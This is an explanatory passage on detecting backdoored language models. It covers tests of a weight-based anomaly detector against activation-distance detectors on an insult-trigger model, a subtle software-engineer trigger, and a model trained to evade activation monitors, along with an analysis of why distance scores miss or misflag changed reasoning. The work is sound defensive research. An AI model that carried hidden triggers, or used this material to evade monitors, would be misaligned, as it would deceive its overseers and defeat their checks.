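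Keenan and colleagues tested the new method mainly on backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that a particular trigger sets off. One language model replied with an insult whenever the prompt contained a fixed tag. After enough training, activation-based detectors did well on this model too, with AUROCs from 0.94 to 0.97. Another model had a subtler trigger and gave the same reply when a biography in the prompt implied that the user was a software engineer. On that model, the new method scored 0.982, while the best activation-based detector reached 0.761 and Mahalanobis distance fell to 0.554. Activation-based detectors also did worse on a model trained to evade them. The new method still worked on that model, but nobody had trained the model to evade it.

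On the quirky models, a version of the method that uses all the test inputs together scored a perfect 1.0. The test covered only addition, with questions no harder than the trusted ones, and Mahalanobis distance had already scored 1.0 on addition with harder questions, so the result adds less than it seems to. Testing the method on populations and sentiment with Llama would have been much more useful.

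ARC's proposal allows for a few bad reasons in the trusted data, and Keenan and colleagues tested a similar case on an image classifier. When 5 per cent of the trusted images contained the same trigger as the test images, the AUROC of the basic score fell from 0.984 to 0.931. The method took about 12 seconds per input on a language model with two billion parameters, compared with a tenth of a second for the activation-based detectors, so Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster detector first and checking only the inputs it flags.

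### When distance and reason come apart

A network's full set of activations records its whole computation, so if the network produces the same output for two different reasons, the activations must differ somewhere. But a distance score does not show which differences matter.

The distance can therefore be large even when the reason for the output is the usual one. In the example with two activations, a much brighter lamp in the vault might raise both to 5. The distance is then 5.1, more than the 4.5 for the photograph, even though the camera is still picking up light from the diamond. Similarly, when EleutherAI plotted Mistral's activations on the population questions, one of the main directions of variation separated easy normal questions from hard ones, even though the model had not switched to Bob's rule. That direction may have tracked the size of the number in the question.

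The distance can also be small when a predictor reaches its output for a different reason. Suppose a predictor has 4,096 independent, normally distributed activations, and only one of them indicates that a photograph covers the lens. In ordinary scenes, d² averages 4,096 with a standard deviation of about 91. A theft that moves that activation by five standard deviations adds only about 25 to d², which gives an AUROC of 0.58. Llama's results on populations may be an example, since it followed a different rule for Bob but its activations barely separated the two kinds of character.

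ARC's method is meant to avoid both mistakes, since π should cover the brighter lamp but not the photograph, regardless of how much either one changes the activations. The failures of distance-based detectors, and their successes on planted habits, are therefore only weak evidence about whether ARC's method would work.

The method that changes the weights ignores many irrelevant differences, but it could still miss the photograph. The predictor would forecast that footage using much of the same knowledge of light, lenses and diamonds that it uses for an ordinary scene. Weight changes that damage one forecast might then damage the other, so the correlation would stay high even though the diamond was gone. A planted insult is easier to catch because it has much less in common with the model's ordinary answers.
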